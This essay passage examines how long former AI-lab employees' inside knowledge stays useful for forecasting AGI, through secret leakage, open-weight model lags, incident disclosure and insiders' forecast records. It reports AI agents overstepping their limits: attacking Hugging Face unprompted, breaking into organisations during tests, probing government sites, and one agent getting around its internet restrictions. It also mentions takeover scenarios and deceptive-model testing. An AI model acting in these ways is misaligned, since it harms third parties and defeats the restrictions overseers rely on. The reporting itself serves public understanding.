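where N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) and D is the number of tokens of training data. OpenAI had advised in 2020 that a lab with a bigger budget should spend most of it on a bigger model. DeepMind found that the model and the data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², so the best size for a given budget is

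N = √(C/120)

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. According to the formula, a model of about 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the same amount of computation. DeepMind trained a model of that size, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most tests.

In 2021, a forecaster who knew this could have predicted that the labs would soon get noticeably better models out of the chips they already had. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could control how long that advantage lasted, because a third company knew the same thing and chose to publish it.

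A secret is much less secure when several companies know it than when only one does. If each company has a 5% chance of leaking it every month, the median time before it gets out is about 13 months with one company, but only four or five with three. A former insider who believes that only her own lab knows something, when two others have also worked it out, will expect her advantage to last about three times as long as it is likely to.

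The Chinchilla ratio no longer describes what companies do. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings on downloadable models, by August 2025 recent models had been trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the ratio recommends. One reason is that smaller models are cheaper to run, so it can be worth training them for longer than the ratio suggests. Someone who used the 2022 ratio to guess the size of such a model from its training compute would get an answer about four and a half times too large.

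### How reasoning training got out

The method behind OpenAI's reasoning models took longer to become public. The press reported on Q* in November 2023, OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper describing how it had trained the model. The gap between the first press reports and a published recipe was therefore 14 months, which is close to the delays in Mansfield's survey. But OpenAI had been working on reasoning for some time before November 2023, so its first researchers on reasoning were ahead for longer.

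DeepSeek published its recipe for a reasoning model a little over four months after o1 came out, and several other labs also released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, in that once one lab has shown something is possible, others put much more effort into doing it too. It also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, although they had little public information to work from.

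By releasing o1, OpenAI revealed that this kind of training worked, which was the fact that mattered most to forecasters. It kept the method secret and hid the model's raw chain of thought from users. DeepSeek may well have found a different method, so OpenAI's could still be partly secret.

Knowing how o1 was trained could even have misled a former employee. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. If that guess is right, an employee who had seen how much computing o1 needed might reasonably have expected smaller companies to take much longer to catch up than DeepSeek did.

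### What open-weight models can tell us

Most secrets don't have a publication date like Chinchilla's, so people often use the lag between closed and open-weight models as an indirect measure, as Buck does. Estimates of the lag differ quite a lot:

| Test | Period | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
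| Benchmarks with private questions | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| UK government cyber tests | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months is the best known, but it is probably too low as a measure of how quickly company secrets reach outsiders. For each day in the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for errors in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

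That test is generous, and when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in the same period was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the rate the best public score has been rising, about 14 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of about 7 points for 2023 to 2025, so open-weight models seem to have fallen slightly further behind, though the change is not much more than the margin of error.

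There are two independent estimates for cyber tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5. These results put it four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two organizations used different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap had started to grow again.

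Even GLM-5.2 was well short of the best closed models of its time. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought it was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest American models. The lags in the table measure how old closed models were when open ones matched them, so they don't show how long it will take to match the closed models that are still ahead.

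### Copying a model without learning its secrets

The lag between closed and open-weight models understates how long methods stay secret if open-weight developers rely on distillation, which copies a stronger model's abilities but not its methods. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller model scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1.

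Copying a model this way doesn't take much data either. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to copy R1's reasoning, and that another Chinese company, MiniMax, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Copying a model works less well as the copy gets smaller, and a company that wants its model to reason well in many different settings probably also has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself. To do that, it needs to find out at least some of what the frontier labs know.

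A shortage of computing power distorts the lag in the opposite direction, making secrets seem to last longer than they do. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) combined. Even if these two companies had known every detail of a new model on the day it came out, they would still have needed perhaps three months to train their own versions. Some of the lag is this training time, when the method is no longer secret.

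Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. If they already knew everything they needed, they could skip most of those experiments. This suggests that a good deal of know-how still hasn't reached them. The amount of experimentation is better evidence than benchmark scores for judging how long methods stay secret.

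The lag is most useful to forecasters as an estimate of when outsiders can examine a comparable model themselves. About four to ten months after a closed model comes out, anyone with enough hardware can download one that is roughly as good, study its internals and run any tests they like. After that, a former employee's experience with the closed model is much less valuable.

### What employers will pay to keep quiet

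Employers that use non-competes must decide how long a leaver's knowledge is worth protecting. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using them to stop some of its AI staff in the UK from joining rivals for up to a year, while still paying them. Six months was common for people working on its Gemini models, and a year was more common for senior researchers. One former employee complained that a year is a very long time in AI.

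In 1999, a New York court had said much the same about the internet industry. Mark Schlack was in charge of content at EarthWeb, which ran websites for computing professionals. He had resigned after less than a year to join a competitor, and his contract barred him from working for certain rivals for 12 months. In EarthWeb v. Schlack, the judge refused to enforce the restriction. He doubted that it covered the new job, and he also thought 12 months was too long for such a fast-moving industry, in which a year out of work was "several generations, if not an eternity".

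The length of a non-compete is a poor guide to how long inside knowledge about AI stays useful to forecasters, because the term protects the commercial value of what someone knows. So forecasters can't conclude that inside knowledge lasts six to twelve months just because a well-informed employer was willing to pay for that long and a judge thought even a year was too much. A rival might pay millions for the exact mix of data in Gemini's training set, which would tell a forecaster almost nothing about when AGI will arrive. News that Google's latest training run had been a disappointment would be much more useful to the forecaster than to the rival.

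The length of a non-compete also depends on factors other than secrecy. DeepMind benefits from keeping a talented researcher away from OpenAI for a year even if everything she knows is already public. A long non-compete may also discourage her from resigning. British courts enforce non-competes only if they are reasonable, so a company that wanted a five-year term couldn't enforce it.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements against employees, with very few exceptions. A researcher there can leave one lab on Friday and start at another on Monday. She still can't legally hand over her old employer's trade secrets, but she probably can't avoid using what she has learned about which ideas are worth trying. Know-how probably spreads between the Californian labs faster than DeepMind's contracts would suggest, though the public doesn't necessarily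 hear about it any sooner.

### How long incidents stay private

The delay is sometimes directly measurable for safety incidents. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. Executives had told employees in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public. Someone who left OpenAI in May 2023 would have known about the theft for more than a year before the Times reported it.

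Companies disclosed the main incidents of 2026 faster than that. On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The tests went back to April, so the public may have waited three months or more to hear about the earliest incident. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press. It reported within five days that an agent had got around its internet restrictions in a training run on 20 September.

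The attack on Hugging Face was unusual because the public learned of it before the company responsible knew of its own involvement. OpenAI's agents carried it out between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An employee who resigned from OpenAI on 17 July would have had no inside knowledge of the attack.

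She would also have missed most of the detail. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack. Nearly everything people now know about how the agents behaved comes from investigations that began after she would have left, so being at the company during the attack would have been much less useful to her than being there for the investigations.

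As with unreleased models, these delays leave out anything still secret. A count made before July 2024 would have missed the 2023 theft, so a few quick disclosures in 2026 don't show that companies now report everything within three months.

Some delay in publishing details is also reasonable. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A company that immediately published exactly how its agents had broken into somebody's network would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. It could still promptly disclose that a break-in had happened, which is most of what a forecaster needs.

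Incidents help predict AGI mainly when they reveal what a model can do. A forecaster who learned in July 2026 that AI agents had attacked a real company without anyone telling them to had good reason to revise her estimate of how capable they were. The messages stolen in 2023 would have interested security experts and OpenAI's competitors, but the theft itself is not evidence of how close anyone is to AGI.

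### Rules that shorten the delay

Outsiders would depend less on leaks and former employees if independent people could look inside the labs while work was under way. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. How much this helps the public depends on what the evaluators may publish. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic was heavily redacted. If that is typical, embedded evaluators will mean more people who know a company's secrets but can't share them, although their overall conclusions should still be more current than anything a former employee remembers.

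California has gone further and made some reporting compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law therefore covers models that the public can't use and may not know about. Developers must send the summaries every three months, unless they tell the office that they will follow another reasonable schedule.

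Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the 15 days run from discovery, the rule would not have helped before OpenAI realised what its agents had done. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow, since in most cases somebody must have been hurt, or the model must have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company would probably not always qualify.

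The public can't read the reports either. Companies submit their summaries of internal risks confidentially, and the law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from California's rules on public records. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the state legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also publish a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information on critical incidents, but this requirement doesn't cover the risk summaries. A state legislator may therefore be able to learn within three months what a company thinks about the risks of its unreleased models, while a journalist or an independent forecaster will still have to ask a former employee.

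## How forecasts by former insiders have held up

Asking a former employee when AGI will arrive is worthwhile only if people like her forecast it better than everyone else. Buck's estimate and the case for a longer advantage both depend on her having been ahead when she left. A third position is that inside information never helped much with this question, so she had little advantage to lose.

Most of the uncertainty about AGI concerns things that nobody at any company knows yet. An employee may know what the next model can do, but she doesn't know whether today's methods will keep working until 2030. Suppose an outsider's forecast typically misses by six years, and not knowing what the labs have already built contributes half a year of error. Independent errors add up as squares, so removing that half-year leaves a typical error of

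√(6² − 0.5²) ≈ 5.98 years

This is an improvement of about a week. The numbers are invented, and a bigger secret would help more. If inside knowledge removed three years' worth of error, the total error would fall to 5.2 years. OpenAI's early results on reasoning may have been a secret of that kind, since progress sped up so much afterwards. To find out which case is more typical, we have to look at the forecasts former insiders have made.

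### Daniel Kokotajlo before and after OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the longest public records of any former insider, but the most admired part of it predates his inside access. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He joined OpenAI the following year as a governance researcher working on scenario planning. The AI Futures Project says the scenario held up well, but he now leads that forecasting group, so it is not a neutral judge. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, thought a number of his predictions "proved prescient".

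Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. A year later he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about it, summarises it as a path to AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Many readers misunderstood his forecast because of the title. His median estimate was the middle of 2028, meaning he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by then.

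By August 2025 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2029, a shift of a year and a half in four months. Another version of *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* reports that in November he said it had moved to the 2030s. In April 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, moved its dates earlier in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" What he had seen at OpenAI didn't change during this time, so it can't explain why his dates moved so much.

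The group has also graded *AI 2027* against events. Measurable progress up to the end of 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure discussed in the comments on the AI Futures Project's February 2026 post. In August the group put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included. It considered the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, very accurate. It considered the mid-2026 chapter less accurate because China's government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects. The group graded its own work and dropped some older predictions from the second round, so some of the rise from 65% may not be real.

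*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, which is still a good result for such a bold forecast, but it is hard to attribute that result to inside knowledge. Kokotajlo's co-authors came from outside the labs, and the scenario was wrong about some things you would expect a former employee to know. It imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors later thought the top American labs were within about two months of each other. One reader remarked that the public now got the best coding models about a month after the companies did, sooner than *AI 2027* had led him to expect, and one of the authors agreed. That observation was out of date two months later, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but didn't release it.

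*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The authors explained that METR hadn't yet published its study, which timed experienced programmers and found that AI tools made them 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. In hindsight, they think the speed-up didn't reach the level they had assumed until the end of 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until a year before *AI 2027* came out, but he still needed a public experiment to correct his estimate.

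### What his revisions rest on

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their favourite method starts from the speed-up that AI already gives those engineers, which they call uplift. If U is the present speed-up (2 means twice as fast) and U − 1 doubles every d months, then the number of months until the speed-up reaches 20 is

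t = d × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo thinks a speed-up of about 20 would correspond to an automated coder. His median estimates in August 2026 were 2 for U and five months for d, which puts an automated coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. This calculation simplifies the group's full model, but the group says the results are similar.

Much of the answer depends on U, and Kokotajlo has several sources for it that disagree. METR's newer study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour that goes into AI research. Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, and their average answer was 4. Starting in August 2026 and keeping the doubling time at five months, the formula gives very different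 dates:

| Present speed-up | Source | Months to go | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate | 24 | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's own median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time also depends partly on whose judgment he trusts. In Anthropic's staff surveys, U rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so U − 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos was unusually good for its date. He then chose five months, partly out of respect for Greenblatt and his colleague Eli Lifland, who both thought the doubling was slower.

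Some of the information in these inputs is hard for most people to get, but Kokotajlo didn't learn it at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff answered the April survey two years after he left OpenAI, and he hadn't worked at Anthropic. Greenblatt doesn't work at a lab. Kokotajlo gets this information as a well-connected outsider, much as Buck does.

The inside information may also be the least reliable part of the calculation. METR's 2025 study gives good reason to doubt people's impressions of how much AI speeds them up, and Kokotajlo's group thinks Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate. The group argues that a constant exaggeration wouldn't explain why the reported speed-up rose so quickly. That is reasonable, but growing enthusiasm for a new model could easily have increased the exaggeration over those seven months.

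The group also makes the forecast from METR's time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and the group admits it may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what it already thought.

Lifland, who has no background at a frontier AI company, worked on *AI 2027* with a former insider. When it came out, the group's model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder. Lifland distrusted the model, and working with a former insider didn't persuade him to adopt the earlier date. He put his own median at 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better answer, but the milestone hasn't arrived, so it isn't yet known whether he was right.

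### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

On 30 September 2026, almost two and a half years after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo spoke to a Senate subcommittee about the attack on Hugging Face. In his opening statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AI doing the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He told the senators that forecasting had been part of his job at OpenAI, which might have led them to think the date came from his work there.

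The evidence he gave the senators was all more recent. He said that AI now writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, described the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and cited recent estimates that both companies spend around half their computing power on AI research and development. He also quoted Dan Selsam, a current OpenAI researcher, who had written in his publicly available *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that he barely looks at raw code any more.

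Kokotajlo did draw on his time at OpenAI when he talked about how companies behave. He told the senators he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. Five days later, at a New York City Council hearing, he described a culture of moving fast and breaking things. In OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, he says he saw this himself at OpenAI and still hears about it from friends there and at Anthropic. His direct observations were from 2024 at the latest, but his friends can tell him whether the culture has changed. That makes him a better witness on company culture than a former insider without such contacts, although friends who talk to a prominent critic may share his views.

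Marius Hobbhahn, another witness at the Senate hearing, gave a similar date although he had never been a lab employee. He runs Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He said the labs could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hobbhahn said only that this could happen, whereas Kokotajlo gave even odds, so their forecasts may differ more than their dates do. Apollo's work also gives Hobbhahn a closer view of new models than most people have.

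### Four people who left OpenAI in early 2024

Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Andrej Karpathy all left OpenAI between February and April 2024 and later made well-known forecasts about AGI. They had worked there at the same time, so if their forecasts of when AGI would arrive depended mostly on knowing the company's secrets, those forecasts should have been fairly close.

Saunders resigned in February, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. In September he told the Senate it was plausible that somebody could build AGI "in as little as three years", which would be September 2027. According to The Decoder, his evidence was o1's results in mathematics and programming contests. He said o1 did better than he did in an area relevant to his own job. OpenAI had released o1 seven months after he left and only days before he spoke,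 so the senators could have looked up the same results. He may have known about the early work on reasoning while he was at OpenAI, but he didn't offer that as evidence.

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on the safety of future, more capable systems until the company fired him in April 2024. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated how much computing power and better algorithms had contributed to the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. If both trends continued, he expected another jump of about that size by 2027. He said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Buck also hears this kind of semi-public gossip, and readers could check the rest of the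 argument without relying on Aschenbrenner's experience at OpenAI.

Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, left the company for the second time in February 2024. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He pointed out that AI agents couldn't keep learning as they worked or use a computer well enough, and that coding agents had been little help with an unusual program he was writing. Anyone using the public models could have noticed the same problems, though few people would have been as good at judging how long it would take to fix them.

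He soon found the public models much more useful. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In January 2026 he said he had gone within a few weeks from writing most of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. He was talking about programming and didn't give a new date for AGI. Still, two months with newly released tools had changed his opinion of coding agents more than anything he remembered from OpenAI could have.

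The four forecasts range from 2027 to about 2035, partly because the forecasters were predicting different things. Saunders used OpenAI's definition of AGI, while Kokotajlo's latest forecast is about automating AI research, which could happen years before AI can do most other jobs. Saunders and Aschenbrenner also said only that an early date was plausible, so someone could agree with both and still think 2035 was more likely. The four forecasters also had different levels of access, because OpenAI restricted who could see its most sensitive projects.

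The former employees' reasons for leaving may explain more of the spread in their forecasts than their inside knowledge does. Saunders and Kokotajlo resigned because they had lost faith in how OpenAI would handle AGI, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to resign over that. Karpathy did not leave in protest. If the people who speak to legislators are mostly those who left in alarm, legislators will hear earlier dates than former employees as a whole would give. Four people are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a reason not to average the dates given by those who testify.

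### More recent departures

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, knew the company's research better than almost anyone when he left in September 2024. In an interview with Sequoia Capital the following year, he claimed that the breakthroughs needed for AGI had already been made. If he is right, the remaining work is mostly to improve and scale up known methods, which would make very late dates less likely. But that work could take three years or fifteen, so even a former head of research's opinion doesn't narrow down the date much.

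Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, left the company on 10 February 2026. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported his prediction that "recursive self-improvement loops", in which AI systems improve their successors, would be live within 12 months, and asked Kokotajlo's group how much weight to give it. People could disagree about whether the prediction has already come true, because AI already writes much of the code that the labs use to build new models.

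Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He had left OpenAI earlier that year, so his knowledge of OpenAI was older than his knowledge of Anthropic. On the day he resigned, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof and told the public about the model that had produced it. Coxon had been gone from OpenAI for months, so unless former colleagues had told him, he learned of that model when everyone else did. His knowledge of Anthropic's models was only four weeks old when he testified in New York on 5 October.

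At the hearing, he said there had been a milestone of building an automated AI researcher in about 2027 or 2028. He described it as months away and "not decades or even 5 years", according to OhmyNews. It was useful for the council to hear this from someone who had worked at two labs, but the date added little because OpenAI had already announced that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. A milestone is also only a target, and the people who set it may not expect to reach it on time.

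Coxon's best-known statement is about AI's danger, not when AGI will arrive. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* quotes him as saying that the top AI companies know AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* and Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* both report that he said in New York that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. They were estimating different things, so it's hard to say how far they disagree. Their estimates also depend heavily on how governments and companies will react, which neither of them could have learned from Anthropic's internal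 documents.

### Which forecasts can be scored

None of the dates forecast for AGI has arrived yet, so the record consists mostly of how fast AI has progressed and how often people have revised their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Left | Forecast made | Claim | Main evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | April 2025 | AGI at the end of 2027 in the scenario; median mid-2028 | Public trends and modelling | Pace about 70–90% of the scenario's by August |
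| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | September 2026 | 50% chance that AI does all AI research by the end of 2028 | Public reports, staff surveys, private estimates | Open |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 | June 2024 | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | Public trends, own ideas, gossip | Open |
| Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | September 2024 | AGI plausible in as little as three years | o1's public results | Open until September 2027 |
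| Karpathy | OpenAI, February 2024 | October 2025 | AGI about a decade away | Weaknesses of public models | Open until about 2035 |
| McGrew | OpenAI, September 2024 | 2025 | The breakthroughs for AGI already exist | Experience of research methods | No date to score |
| Ba | xAI, February 2026 | February 2026 | Self-improvement loops within 12 months | Unclear | Open until February 2027, but vague |
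| Coxon | OpenAI, earlier in 2026; Anthropic, September 2026 | October 2026 | Automated AI researcher in about 2027–28 | A company milestone | Open |

Several of these forecasts will be hard to score even when their dates arrive. If September 2027 passes without AGI, Saunders could still say that it had been plausible. Kokotajlo gave a probability, which is better, but a single 50% forecast scores 0.25 on the squared-error rule whether or not the event happens. Judging whether he is a good forecaster requires scoring many of his predictions, and *AI 2027* is valuable mainly because it contains so many.

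The group's forecasts since August also assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. If governments slow the labs down and the automated coder arrives in 2031, the group could fairly say that its forecast never applied. Anyone scoring the forecast would then have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without the slowdown.

Early evidence supports forecasts of short timelines, at least for automating AI research. OhmyNews reports that, by a measure Anthropic defined itself, the share of the company's AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But the last parts of the work may be much harder to automate than the first. Anthropic also published the figures, so people who have never worked at a lab can use them too.

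### Company staff compared with other forecasters

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of AI industry workers, academic computer scientists, economists and policy specialists on its panel. If working at a company gave people a large advantage, you would expect the industry group's forecasts to differ from the others. However, that group isn't limited to the few labs that train the most capable models, so averaging could have hidden a real difference among their staff.

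The panel's dates are much later than those of most former insiders. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel used a demanding definition of AGI, in which AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Differing definitions therefore explain part of the 20-year gap, but probably not all of it.

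The outsiders could easily be the ones who are wrong. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked people for the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% on average, and specialists in AI and related risks said 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Knowing the field helped a little, but both groups' estimates were far too low. An OpenAI employee who had seen the company's unreleased model in June 2025 would probably have given a much higher probability, but by then the contest was only weeks away. If AGI does arrive around 2030, former insiders as a group will have been closer than the panel, possibly in part because of what they saw at work.

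Long experience inside a lab doesn't prevent surprises either. Selsam has been at OpenAI for almost five years and helped pioneer the training of models to reason in a chain of thought. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he says he had expected language models to follow the path of earlier AI methods, which matured into ordinary, limited technologies. He changed his mind as the models improved. He still thinks they learn far less efficiently than people do, but he no longer thinks this meaningfully limits the danger.

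### Forecasters without access to secrets

Intelligence agencies offer a better test of how much secrets help, because there have been many more questions and the answers are now known. Between 2011 and 2015, a US government research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events, such as elections and conflicts. Thousands of volunteers took part through the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead. In 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. People often cite this figure as proof that secret information helps very little.

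Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, argue that it proves much less. They examined a study by Goldstein and colleagues that compared the volunteers with a prediction market for intelligence analysts, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast. The volunteers were about a third more accurate when the project combined their forecasts with its best formula, which gave more weight to better forecasters and pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. But when the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The formula probably explains most of the advantage, and it might have improved the analysts' forecasts too.

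Even the weaker result is evidence against the value of secret information, because people with access to classified material did no better than volunteers who mostly read the news when both groups used similar methods. However, many analysts may have put little effort into their prediction market, so their forecasts might have understated what they knew. Stastny and Lehner (2018) also found that the analysts' market was more accurate than written intelligence reports, although people with classified access produced both. Mandel (2019) thought it was too soon to accept this finding, because the reports rarely stated probabilities and other people had to infer them from the wording.

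Staff at an AI company may have a larger advantage than intelligence analysts do, because they are predicting something that their own company is building, and its managers can decide when to release it. Analysts have no such control over the events they forecast, such as the fall of a foreign government. But the analysts in the tournament still had their access when they made their forecasts, and a former employee has lost hers.

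### Betting on release dates

There is some evidence that company staff have used inside information to bet on short-term events. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events, including when companies will launch products.

WIRED also described how Unusual Whales, a financial data company, analyzed suspicious bets on OpenAI's announcements. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 new accounts bet a total of about $309,000 on the correct outcome. The accounts were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI staff owned any of them. If they did, the bets would be unusually good evidence, since people who risk that much money presumably believe they know something.

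The timing would also fit an advantage that lasts days or weeks. Someone who was sure of a launch date months ahead could usually have got a better price by betting early. People who wait until the last two days may be trying not to attract attention, or may have learned the date only shortly beforehand. OpenAI changed its plans for o3 twice in under four months, so an employee who bet on the original plan would have lost money.

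## When to treat a former insider's forecast as an ordinary outside view

Inside information may help someone bet on a product launch two days away, but people usually want a former insider to tell them when AGI will arrive. Whether her access should count for anything depends on what her answer rests on. A listener can find out most of that with five questions:

1. What is the claim about? Knowledge of a coming release goes out of date within months, while knowledge of a method or of how an organisation behaves can last for years. A date years away depends mostly on things nobody knows yet.
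2. Does it depend on private facts? If she could have reached the same date from published papers and benchmark scores, her access adds nothing.
3. How old are those facts? Their age runs from the day she learned them, which may be long before she resigned.
4. Has anyone published them since, or has a newer model or a changed plan overtaken them?
5. Does she still hear news from inside the company?

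Listeners should treat a former insider's forecast as an ordinary outside view if it depends on no private facts, or only on ones that have since become public or outdated. If some of her private facts are still secret and relevant, only the part of the forecast that depends on them deserves extra weight.

The date a former insider forecasts for AGI depends partly on what she means by AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from one survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the definition fixed, the framing of a question could move the answers by 10 to 15 years. A former insider's forecast of 2028 and a public forecast of 2034 may therefore differ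 only because of how each defines AGI or frames the question.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* advises asking people how they arrived at their dates, which helps show whether private facts matter. A listener could also ask a former insider for both the date she believes and the date she would have given from public evidence alone. If both are 2029, her access made no difference. If they are 2028 and 2033, private information has moved her forecast five years earlier, and it is worth asking how old that information is. She may not be able to separate the two cleanly, since years of talking to colleagues will also have influenced how she reads the public evidence.

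### What a confidentiality agreement hides

Suppose a former researcher says she expects AGI in 2028 partly because of something she isn't allowed to discuss. Her listeners can't tell whether she has understood the secret correctly, whether it supports 2028, or whether another lab has already published the same thing. She could say this whether she had seen a real breakthrough or had put too much faith in one lucky experiment.

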